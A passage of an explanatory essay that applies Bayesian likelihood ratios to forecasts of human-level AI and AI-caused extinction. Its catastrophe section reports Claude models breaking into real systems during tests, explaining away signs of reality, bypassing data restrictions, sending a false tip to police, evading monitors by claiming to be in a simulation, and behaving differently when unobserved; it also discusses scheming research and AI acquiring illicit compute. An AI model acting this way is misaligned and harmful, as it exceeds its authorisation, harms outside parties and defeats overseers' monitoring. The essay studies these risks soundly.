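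He describes the 50-year figures as the risk in the first 50 years of superhuman AI, but his summary presents them as the risk by 2070. That would be right only if such AI had existed since about 2020. A forecaster who wants the risk by 2070 would need to reduce the figures to allow for the chance that superhuman AI arrives late or never.

Freitas-Groff also estimated the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control, with means of 16% to 26%. These shares aren't probabilities of catastrophe, since people might still decide what the AI does with the resources.

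He offers the priors as a starting point and encourages readers to adjust them by intuition. In a footnote he says he would favour doing this by asking what odds ratio each argument implies, but he doesn't estimate any. The amount of evidence readers would need depends heavily on which mean they choose. Reaching 20% takes a combined likelihood ratio of 6.4 from a prior of 3.75%, and about 780 from a prior of 0.032%.

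### Updating an expert's own estimate

Other forecasters start from an expert's opinion instead of a historical frequency. The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger did this in a 2025 post, *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*. An AI is scheming if it performs well in training to protect its own long-term goals. Roger might have guessed in 2022 that the first AIs able to speed up alignment research tenfold had a 25% chance of scheming. In the post, he put the chance at 15%.

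His main evidence was DeepSeek r1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. Roger thought such a model had enough information about AI training, and enough room for reasoning, that it could plausibly have schemed. Yet he saw no traces of scheming in the written reasoning of current models in ordinary training, even in r1-Zero, a version whose developers put no pressure on the reasoning to look harmless. He thought this was because these models' reasoning stays close to the human writing they were first trained on, and further training mostly adds tricks for solving particular problems.

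Roger doesn't state a likelihood ratio, but his two probabilities imply one:

(15/85) / (25/75) = 0.53

He treated what he had learned as about half as likely in a world where those future AIs will scheme as in one where they won't. This is a modest update of a little under 3 decibans. The ratio doesn't determine the two likelihoods, which could be 48% and 90%, or 10% and 19%.

The ratio is also less precise than it looks, because Roger was reconstructing what he would have said three years earlier. If his estimate in 2022 had been 20%, the ratio would be 0.71, and if it had been 30%, 0.41. He mentions evidence that points the other way, such as models that scheme when researchers put them under pressure, but doesn't say how much weight he gives it. Part of the change in his estimate also came from arguments he hadn't considered, and it is hard to say how probable an argument is under each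 hypothesis.

One reader instead said that r1 doesn't scheme because it has no hidden goals and doesn't work over long enough periods for them to matter. If so, r1's clean record would be almost as likely whether or not more capable AIs will scheme, and the likelihood ratio should be closer to 1.

In 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt started from a 25% chance of scheming and set out in advance how future evidence would move it. This stops a forecaster from choosing a convenient likelihood ratio after seeing the result. Suppose a forecaster at 25% thinks there is a 70% chance that the next generation of models will show no signs of scheming, and would drop to 15% if that happened. By conservation of expected evidence, they must rise to 48% if signs do appear. Their answers also imply that the chance of seeing no signs is 42% if the later AIs will scheme and 79% if they won't.

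Davidson lists the evidence his prior leaves out, so readers know what they can still add. By contrast, an expert's prior of 25% already reflects everything that person had read and thought about, and nobody else can tell exactly what that was. Someone who borrows the number and then applies a likelihood ratio for a well-known experiment may be counting that experiment twice.

### Forecasters who barely moved

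The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI to test whether discussion could bring their estimates closer together. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with strong records of predicting world events, put it at 0.12%. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), the journal version of the study, calls the exercise an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

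According to a summary of Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024), neither group significantly changed its position. The groups disagreed mainly about the long-term future of AI and which side had the burden of proof. The journalist Dylan Matthews argued that a lack of information or exposure to other views can't explain the disagreement, since the project gave the groups plenty of both and their beliefs didn't move much.

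The groups' odds differ by a factor of about 210, or 23 decibans. A sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 210 to reach 20%, and few single observations about AI are nearly that strong. A sceptic who doubled their estimate would move by only 0.12 percentage points. Agreeing about new evidence could make the groups look further apart. If both accepted a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of catastrophe, the sceptics would rise to 1.2% and the concerned group to 71%.

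A dispute about the burden of proof is largely a dispute about the prior, so the result is consistent with the groups having different priors and weighing the evidence in similar ways. Alternatively, the participants may have already known most of the arguments, in which case they were right not to count them again. Or they may have updated too little, as people usually do in urn experiments when the evidence is strong. The institute's conditional trees could help distinguish these explanations. If both groups' answers implied similar likelihood ratios for the same future event, the disagreement would lie mostly in the priors.

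## A worked estimate of when human-level AI will arrive

We can estimate the probability that human-level AI will arrive between the start of 2027 and the end of 2036 by starting with Davidson's calendar-year prior and adjusting it for evidence he left out. Throughout, we use his definition of human-level AI, which is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost.

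Davidson counted 64 failed years to the end of 2020. Six more make 70, if we write off the last few weeks of 2026. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, the chance of no success in the next ten years is

(300 − 1 + 70) / (300 − 1 + 70 + 10) = 369/379

The chance of success is therefore 10/379, or 2.6%, which is odds of 1 to 37.

The likelihoods used below to adjust this prior are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and a reasonable forecaster could double or halve several.

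If human-level AI doesn't arrive by 2036, the prior implies a 14% chance that it arrives between 2037 and 2100 and an 86% chance that it takes longer. Impressive AI in 2026 is more likely in the first case than in the second, so each likelihood under the alternative hypothesis has to average over both.

### The length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete, based on the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers fit a curve to each agent's successes and failures to find its 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time.

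METR published its latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 20, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the trend continued, the task length would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months.

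Nobody knows what horizon would amount to human-level AI, so this trend alone can't give an arrival date. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubted that any finite horizon would correspond even to the full automation of coding. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark. The human times come from skilled people who were new to the project, so a week-long task is closer to a contractor's first week than to an experienced employee's week.

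Equal multiples of task length aren't equal steps in difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, the relationship between length and difficulty is close to regular, so this finding isn't a reason to dismiss recent doublings.

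The horizons are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human task times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A 40-hour horizon might really be as short as 17 hours or as long as 92. This hardly affects the likelihood ratio, because even 17 hours would have been very surprising to someone who knew only Davidson's prior.

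If human-level AI will arrive by 2036, we would expect agents that can do week-long technical tasks by late 2026, unless most of the progress comes late or from a different kind of system. A probability of 60% for such agents seems fair. Suppose the probability is 25% if human-level AI arrives between 2037 and 2100, and 7.5% if it takes longer. The weighted average of these two is 0.14 × 25% + 0.86 × 7.5%, or about 10%, so the likelihood ratio is 60% / 10%, or about 6.

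That ratio applies only to someone whose prior doesn't already include benchmark results. A forecaster who had followed the trend should adjust less. Ajeya Cotra predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. She reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that a model with an estimated horizon of 12 hours had appeared within weeks, and that her forecast already looked much too cautious. METR has since changed its tasks, so the comparison is rough. But if Cotra gave a week-long horizon a 20% chance, seeing one could raise her probability of any hypothesis at most fivefold.

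### Mathematics

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the computer-checked proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen it. The dispute matters a little to this estimate because a proof that follows a human's idea is weaker evidence of general ability than one that doesn't.

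Human-level AI must be able to do research mathematics, but it might not gain that ability years before it can do everything else. Suppose results like this by 2026 had a 50% chance if human-level AI will arrive by 2036. If it won't, suppose the chances are the same as those used for task lengths, which average 10%. The likelihood ratio is then 50% / 10%, or 5.

But a forecaster who has already counted the task lengths can't multiply by 5, for two reasons. The first is that the task lengths were more likely if human-level AI arrives between 2037 and 2100 than if it takes longer, so counting them raises the probability of arrival by 2100 under the alternative from 14% to 36%. The probability of the mathematics under the alternative then becomes 0.36 × 25% + 0.64 × 7.5%, or 13.8%, and the ratio falls from 5 to 3.6.

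The other reason is that the two abilities have a common cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. In both fields computers can check answers, so companies can train models by rewarding correct ones. Once we know that this training has produced agents that can complete week-long programming tasks, success in mathematics is less surprising, whether or not human-level AI is near. If the probability of that success is now 70% under the hypothesis and 35% under the alternative, the likelihood ratio is 2.

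### Computing power, efficiency and spending

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023. The capacity to run AI agents has grown faster. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li reports that it rose 4.6-fold in a year because newer chips run agents more efficiently than their raw speed suggests.

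Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company's recent gains had come mainly from better algorithms rather than bigger training runs, and that it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic is describing its own work, but it would have had more reason to claim the opposite if it wanted to impress investors with its hardware.

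*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. Spending is better evidence than an announcement because faking it would be expensive. But a company would also buy this much computing power if it only expected to sell a lot of useful AI that falls well short of human level.

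Chips and spending belong in the same group of evidence, since the money buys the chips. If human-level AI will arrive by 2036, growth this fast was likely, perhaps 75%. If it won't, the same growth might have had a 25% chance, through a boom in limited but profitable AI. The likelihood ratio is therefore 75/25, or 3.

The first two items already account for most of that. More computing power and better algorithms bring human-level AI closer by making models more capable, and the task lengths and the mathematics measure how capable the models have become. Past growth is then mainly evidence that growth will continue. A forecaster who already knows what the models can do might give growth this fast a 90% chance under the hypothesis and a 70% chance under the alternative, for a ratio of about 1.3.

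### Failures at research and judgment

Models do much worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* described a test in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still didn't fully solve the task.

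Other tests gave similar results. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

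OpenAI's own figures, from *Research acceleration* (2026), show the gap between benchmarks and daily work. Its agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length that benchmarks predict for the same models. The predictions were 33 times too long at OpenAI and 41 times too long at Google. Part of the gap may exist because some of the real tasks were impossible, an objection Naam addresses, but this is unlikely to explain a factor of 33.

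These failures would be more surprising if human-level AI were one year away than if it were nine years away. Suppose the probability of seeing them is 30% if human-level AI arrives between 2027 and 2030, and 70% if it arrives between 2031 and 2036. The prior treats the ten years almost equally, so the average probability is about 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 70%, or 54%. If the probability is 90% when human-level AI doesn't arrive in those ten years, the likelihood ratio is 54% / 90%, or 0.6.

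This item also overlaps with the others. The mathematics received a ratio of only 2 partly because success at checkable problems is weak evidence of ability at other work. Counting the failures in full would count some of that weakness twice. Raising the 54% to 63% corrects for this and gives a ratio of 0.7.

### The estimate

The table lists the likelihoods. The last column gives each item's likelihood ratio conditional on the items above it, as the chain rule requires.

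| Evidence | Probability if human-level AI arrives by 2036 | Probability if not | Ratio on its own | Ratio given the items above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents complete week-long technical tasks | 60% | 10% | 6 | 6 |
| AI solves famous mathematical problems | 50% | 10% | 5 | 2 |
| Computing power, efficiency and spending grow fast | 75% | 25% | 3 | 1.3 |
| Models fail at research and judgment | 54% | 90% | 0.6 | 0.7 |
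| **All four** | | | **54** | **11** |

Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 37 by 54 gives a probability of 59%, while multiplying them by 11 gives 23%. The two estimates differ only in whether the forecaster allowed for overlap among the pieces of evidence.

The first-trial probability matters about as much, as the two ends of Davidson's preferred range show.

| First-trial probability | Prior for 2027–2036 | Ignoring overlap | Allowing for overlap |
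|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 0.9% | 34% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 59% | 23% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 76% | 39% |

The most influential guess in the calculation is the 10% chance of week-long tasks under the alternative. If it were 5%, the answer would rise from 23% to 37%, and if it were 20%, the answer would fall to 13%. Someone who disagrees with 23% should therefore start by asking how surprising today's agents would be if human-level AI were still decades or centuries away.

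### Starting from a prior that counts computing power

Davidson's estimate for 2036 was 4.2% when he counted years as trials and 15% when he counted growth in computing power. Evidence would need a likelihood ratio of 4 to raise the estimate from 4.2% to 15%, so the choice of trial has the same effect as a substantial piece of evidence.

The compute version already reflects growth in computing power, and is higher largely because Davidson expected training runs to grow quickly. A forecaster who starts from 15% and multiplies the odds by 3 for fast growth in computing power gets 35%, but has counted much of that growth twice.

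In the compute version, growth that has already happened without producing human-level AI lowers the estimate. Suppose that N − 1 + n, which represents the first-trial probability and past failures, was 4,000 at the end of 2020, and that Davidson expected three tenfold increases, of 231 trials each, by 2036. The chance of success was then 693/4,693, or 15%. If one of those increases has since happened without success, two remain, and the chance falls to 462/4,693, or 10%.

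The trials count only the size of the largest training run, so some of the scaling evidence is still unused, including the efficiency of the run's algorithms and the number of agents that companies can run afterwards. If Kaplan is right about where recent progress came from, the count leaves out much of the progress made in 2026. A forecaster using the compute version could therefore apply a small ratio for efficiency, and should check how much the largest training runs have grown instead of assuming that they kept pace with chip sales.

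### What other probabilities imply

The calculation also works backwards, from a forecast to the likelihood ratio it implies. A forecaster who gives human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving between 2027 and 2036 has final odds of 1 to 1. If the forecaster started from the central prior odds of 1 to 37, the evidence must have a total likelihood ratio of about 37. The ratio would be 17 with a first-trial probability of 1/100 and 107 with 1/1,000. A 90% forecast implies a ratio of about 330 from the central prior.

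A forecaster would need a likelihood ratio of 37 to reach 50%. Using the likelihoods that allow for overlap, the probability of seeing all four items together is about 24% if human-level AI will arrive by 2036 and 2.2% if it won't. To reach a ratio of 37 by changing only the first number, the forecaster would have to raise it to 81%, and it is hard to believe that anyone could have been so sure of this particular mixture of successes and failures. Changing only the second number would mean cutting it to about 0.6%, which is less implausible. Someone who thinks that current AI would be nearly inconceivable unless human-level AI were close can reach 50% this way, but they should be able to say why a long plateau after 2026 is so unlikely.

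They could also add evidence that none of the four items includes, such as METR's November 5, 2026 study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. If that study had a likelihood ratio of 2 after allowing for everything else, the estimate would rise from 23% to 37%.

### A forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relied heavily on that study. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They had published their previous forecasts less than three months earlier.

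Lifland and colleagues' milestone differs slightly from Davidson's. Theirs requires AI to beat top experts, so human-level AI could arrive first, which would make its probability higher than their forecast. But Davidson requires the AI to cost no more than a person, and the first systems to beat experts might be expensive. Lifland and colleagues also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, at least in their forecast for an earlier milestone, the automation of AI research. A 15% chance of a slowdown that prevented arrival in 2027 would lower a 50% forecast to 42.5%. These adjustments partly cancel, and none changes the size of the problem.

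Davidson's prior for 2027 alone is 1/370, or odds of 1 to 369. Reaching 35% from there takes a likelihood ratio of about 200, reaching 50% takes 369, and reaching 65% takes about 690. (The forecast also covers the last seven weeks of 2026, which would lower these ratios by about an eighth.)

Most of the evidence for human-level AI by 2036 can't provide such a ratio, because it doesn't favour 2027 over the years just after it. Even if the evidence ruled out every date after 2036, 2027 would have only about a 10% chance, because the prior spreads its probability almost evenly over the remaining ten years. To reach 50%, the evidence would also have to be about nine times as likely if human-level AI arrives in 2027 as if it arrives between 2028 and 2036. The ratio would have to be about five to reach 35%, and 16 to reach 65%.

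METR's study is the best candidate. METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). It guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, the remaining steps could take months instead of years.

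But companies that were two or three years from human-level AI would probably see a speed-up too. Suppose a finding like METR's had a 40% chance if human-level AI arrives in 2027, 30% if it arrives between 2028 and 2030, and 5% if it arrives between 2031 and 2036. The average for 2028 to 2036 is 13%, so the finding is three times as likely if human-level AI arrives in 2027 as if it arrives in those later years. That would raise the probability of arrival in 2027 to about 25%, but only if human-level AI were certain to arrive by 2036.

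The finding may also be wrong. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues report that even the most aggressive of their models had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 times by November. Suppose METR would report such a speed-up 80% of the time if it were real and 10% if it were not. The report then has a likelihood ratio of 8, which raises 4% to only 25%. A forecaster who trusted the model should therefore have concluded that METR had probably overestimated the speed-up. Anyone who now believes METR must have decided that the model was poor, yet the new forecast is partly based on that model.

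Most of the other methods Lifland and colleagues used also put the automation of AI research in 2027, and one put it in mid-2028. This agreement is weaker support than it seems because the methods share evidence. Several extrapolate recent trends at Anthropic, and some use METR's estimate directly. They also predict only when AI will automate AI research, and for human-level AI to arrive in the same year, AI would have to beat experts at everything else by the end of that year.

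In response to the study, Davidson wrote in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised, and he moved strongly towards shorter timelines. He thought the speed-up ruled out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold back progress from the start. But he considered it plausible that the shortage would do so later, so fully automating research might not lead quickly to superintelligence.

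Lifland and colleagues could fairly reply that Davidson's prior is the wrong place to start. It gives 2027 almost the same chance as 2036 because it ignores how close researchers are to human-level AI, and Lifland and colleagues argue mainly that researchers are very close. They extrapolate recent trends instead of adjusting a historical frequency. The implied ratio of 369 therefore shows how strong the evidence from their extrapolations has to be, but it doesn't refute them.

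A better base rate for their method would be how often trends like these have held for another year. The recent record is mixed. Cotra's forecast for 2026 proved too low within weeks, and the AI Futures Project's model underestimated the speed-up that METR reported. But Naam found that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents could reliably complete grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, had predicted.

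## A worked estimate of AI catastrophe risk, and the objection that evidence cannot settle it

Human extinction is harder to forecast than human-level AI, because it has never happened and there is no trend to extrapolate. To estimate the probability that AI will cause it by the end of 2070, we can start from three priors. Two are Freitas-Groff's averages, about 0.03% and 4%, although strictly they describe the first 50 years of superhuman AI. The third, 1%, is a round number between them. In odds form, the highest prior is about 140 times the lowest.

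### Why past catastrophes give the wrong base rate

The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, counted 11 catastrophes since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of the world's population in under a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. All were epidemics, wars or famines. Events ten times as deadly are about a tenth as common, so catastrophes that kill 10% of humanity have a rate of 0.2% a year, or about 5% over 25 years.

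Steinhardt's two reference classes give very different estimates when the pattern in the first is extended to human extinction. If events that kill everyone were a tenth as common as those in the previous step, the risk would be 0.02% a year, or 0.9% for the 44 years from 2027 to 2070, which happens to be close to the 1% prior. The other class, the fossil record, suggests about one extinction per species every million years, or 0.004% over 44 years, which is some 200 times lower.

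The pattern probably fails at the extreme because most predators and diseases depend on their victims. As Steinhardt explains, a predator that has eaten most of its prey usually starves, and a germ runs out of hosts, so the survivors recover. The exceptions are newcomers that can survive without the victim, like human hunters who had other food. A count of wars and plagues can't show whether AI would be such an exception. The count also includes every cause of mass death, while the question here is only about AI, which barely existed during the period counted.

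Steinhardt expected AI to add about 10 percentage points to the 5% chance that some catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years. Going from 5% to 15% takes a likelihood ratio of 3.4. He raised the estimate because AI can copy itself, adapt quickly and perhaps coordinate in very large groups, much like the worst killers of the past, although no earlier technology has caused a catastrophe on this scale. To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, a forecaster would have to multiply AI's 10% by the chance that such a catastrophe goes on to kill everyone. The result is 1% if that chance is one in ten, and 0.1% if it is one in a hundred.

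### Laboratory incidents as evidence

On July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them. Anthropic found that the models explained away signs that the systems were real, and that they were willing to cause harm to finish a task.

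Suppose incidents like these had a 90% chance of happening by late 2026 if AI is going to cause human extinction by 2070. The chance is below 100% because the danger could come from a later kind of AI that has little in common with today's. The incidents were still fairly likely if AI isn't going to cause extinction, since companies were giving capable but flawed agents difficult tasks, and one set-up mistake was enough to cause an incident. Suppose the chance was 70% if AI will become very powerful but stay under control, and 45% if progress will stall. If, assuming no extinction, the first case has a 60% probability and the second 40%, the incidents had a weighted average chance of 60%.

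The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Prior odds of 1 to 99 become 1.5 to 99, so a probability of 1% rises to about 1.5%.

Finding the incidents more alarming can't raise the probability much further. Even if they had been certain to happen given that AI is going to cause extinction, the ratio would be only 1/0.6, and the probability would be 1.7%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Jacob Coxon's resignation led millions of people to discover that AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. Reaching 10% from a prior of 1% takes a ratio of 11, which requires evidence that had at most a 9% chance of appearing if AI isn't going to cause extinction. Few people in 2025 would have been 91% sure that no AI agent would break into a real system during a test by the end of 2026.

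Anthropic also found no sign that the models in these incidents had tried to hide their actions, work with other agents or pursue goals beyond the task. If the chance of this finding were 80% in a world heading for extinction and 90% otherwise, its likelihood ratio would be 0.89, which slightly lowers the estimated risk.

The ratio would be lower if the finding were more reliable, but Anthropic was judging its own models and had already revised its assessment once. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September it said that it should not have relied on those statements. One model was also more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. METR agreed to investigate independently.

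Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work and found no other cases as serious. This is less reassuring if the search could have missed such cases. Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. In a separate test of Anthropic's monitoring, some monitors missed the worst incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that it was in a simulation.

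Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder behaviour. Among other things, Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on data, with minimal real-world impact. Someone who already knows about the break-ins would hardly be surprised by this, whether or not a catastrophe is coming. With likelihoods of 95% and 90%, the ratio is 1.06.

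Anthropic's decision to publish all this is probably only weak evidence of a responsible industry. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that a disclosure by OpenAI prompted its investigation. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident with a Claude model five days after Anthropic's first announcement, so outsiders were finding problems too. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised the company for taking two months to tell them about a false tip. Anthropic would probably have disclosed the incidents in either case, so suppose the likelihoods are 85% and 90%, a ratio of 0.94.

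The company's response is about as uninformative. Anthropic paused some tests and added monitors that can block an agent's actions. In October it cut live web access for internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). Most companies would do something similar after bad publicity, so likelihoods of 90% and 95% seem fair.

| Evidence | Probability if AI causes extinction by 2070 | Probability if not | Ratio given the items above |
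|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into real systems during tests | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Anthropic finds no concealment, coordination or wider goals | 80% | 90% | 0.89 |
| Agents take milder unintended actions on real websites | 95% | 90% | 1.06 |
| Anthropic discloses the incidents | 85% | 90% | 0.94 |
| Anthropic tightens its testing | 90% | 95% | 0.95 |
| **All five** | | | **1.26** |

### What rarer evidence could do

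A more expensive response would be stronger evidence. Suppose the chance that Anthropic would stop training more capable models for a year was 2% if AI is going to cause extinction and 10% if it isn't. A halt would then have a ratio of 0.2 and would lower a 1% estimate to 0.2%. (It might also reduce the danger directly, which makes the likelihoods harder to judge, as with Kennedy's warning about Cuba.)

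Evidence in the other direction could be stronger still. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" in Anthropic's models as very unlikely. The term means serious misalignment that Anthropic hasn't detected and that isn't confined to particular situations. The rating rests on four arguments. Two conclude only that such misalignment is unlikely, and the other two that it is somewhat unlikely. Together they can justify "very unlikely" if they don't share a weakness, but a model that recognises when it is being tested might undermine several at once. Anthropic's tests before release had also given it no warning of the misalignment behind the break-ins.

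Suppose investigators had a 20% chance of finding misalignment of this kind by 2030 if AI is going to cause extinction by 2070, and a 1% chance if it isn't. Finding it would have a likelihood ratio of 20. Failing to find it would have a ratio of 80/99 and would lower a 1% prior only to 0.8%. The table shows the effect on each prior.

| Prior | After the break-ins alone | After all five items | If investigators found hidden, pervasive misalignment instead |
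|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.045% | 0.038% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 17% |
| 4% | 5.9% | 5.0% | 45% |

### The argument that the prior decides

After all five items, the estimates still run from 0.038% to 5.0%, and the priors account for the whole difference. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 essay, presents this as a permanent problem. Its author accepts Bayes' rule and argues as follows:

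1. A probability is "canonical" if people with different but reasonable scientific frameworks would reach about the same number from the available evidence.
2. The risk of a huge asteroid impact is canonical, even though nobody has seen one, because observations of orbits bear directly on it.
3. The history of AI so far fits theories that predict catastrophe as well as it fits theories that predict safety. Another safe year therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.
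4. Some events move rival camps in opposite directions. If a new model finds many security flaws, one camp concludes that AI's abilities are outrunning human control, while the other expects the scare to bring better regulation.
5. The evidence therefore doesn't bring the camps together, and each camp's estimate depends on its prior.

The author takes the priors from algorithmic information theory, in which a theory's prior halves with every extra bit needed to describe it. The number of bits depends on the language, and each camp has a language that makes its own ideas short. Suppose one theory gives a 90% risk of catastrophe and another gives 1%. If the first is 5 bits shorter in one camp's language, that camp favours it by 32 to 1 and puts the overall risk at 87%. If it is 5 bits longer in the other camp's language, that camp's odds for it are 1 to 32 and the overall risk is 3.7%. Adding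 moderate theories may not help, because a change of language can change the priors of whole groups of theories at once.

A commenter objected that strong evidence is common. Aliens whose planet had never been hit by a meteor, the commenter argued, could still work out what would happen if one the size of the Moon were heading for them. People who argue about AI also appeal to facts about algorithms, economics and politics, which others can check. The author replied that everyone agrees on how meteors work, but people dispute the mechanism for AI. The author added that if two theories make the same predictions about the present, no amount of thought can show which is right.

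That reply assumes, without showing it, that the theories people actually hold make the same predictions about the evidence so far. Anyone can invent two theories that agree about the past and disagree about the future, such as ordinary gravity and gravity that stops next Tuesday, but the theories people hold often differ on what we should already have seen. Fabien Roger, for example, treated the absence of scheming in current models' ordinary reasoning as about twice as likely if later AIs won't scheme as it would be if they will.

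The third premise is much stronger when it concerns only safe years. If extinction is coming by 2070 and is equally likely in each of the 44 years, one safe year has a likelihood ratio of 43/44, or 0.98. If the danger begins only after 2040, when AI is far more capable, every safe year before then has a ratio of 1. The absence of a catastrophe so far is therefore poor evidence of safety. But the claim that even a thousand years of safe AI would not wash out the priors is too strong. Under a theory that puts the risk at 1% a year, humanity has a 0.004% chance of surviving that long, and the hypothesis of extinction by 2070 would be refuted by 2071.

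The fourth premise is correct, and the break-ins illustrate it. Someone who expects such scares to make governments act might think the break-ins had a 50% chance of happening if the world is heading for extinction and a 65% chance otherwise. The resulting ratio of 0.77 lowers a 0.03% estimate to 0.023%, while the earlier ratio of 1.5 raises a 4% estimate to 5.9%. The two forecasters' odds differed by a factor of 140 before the break-ins and differ by a factor of 270 afterward. They could reduce this kind of disagreement by treating the scare and the government's reaction as separate pieces of evidence, since both forecasters can later see whether the government acted.

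Opposite reactions also don't have to last forever. The author models the gap between the camps as a random walk, in which each observation either widens or narrows the gap. The gap between 0.03% and 4% is about 21 decibans. If each observation changes it by one deciban and 60% of observations narrow it, closing the gap takes just over 100 observations on average. If only 51% narrow it, closing the gap takes over 1,000, and if fewer than half do, the camps will tend to move further apart.

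The essay also objects to vague definitions of catastrophe. Nobody can confirm that humanity has permanently lost its potential, because humanity might recover later, so any workable test will misjudge some futures. This is a good reason not to define catastrophe as a permanent loss of potential, but it doesn't affect a forecast of extinction by 2070.

The proposed remedy is for both camps to name events that would have to come before a catastrophe, and to agree in advance which way each should move their estimates. One example is an AI system that acquires $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own. Suppose both camps think this has a 60% chance of happening by 2035 if AI is going to cause extinction by 2070, and a 10% chance if it isn't. If it happens by 2035, the likelihood ratio is 6 and a forecaster at 1% should move to 5.7%. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.44 and the forecaster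 should move to 0.4%.

One such event won't close the gap between the camps, because both multiply their odds by the same number, but repeated evidence about the underlying theories can. Suppose the camps at 87% and 3.7% see ten independent observations, and both agree that each one is twice as likely under the low-risk theory. The first camp falls to 3.7% and the second to 1.0%, so the gap shrinks from 84 percentage points to less than three. This works only if the camps agree on roughly how strong the evidence is as well as on its direction.

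### Whether the estimates should guide policy

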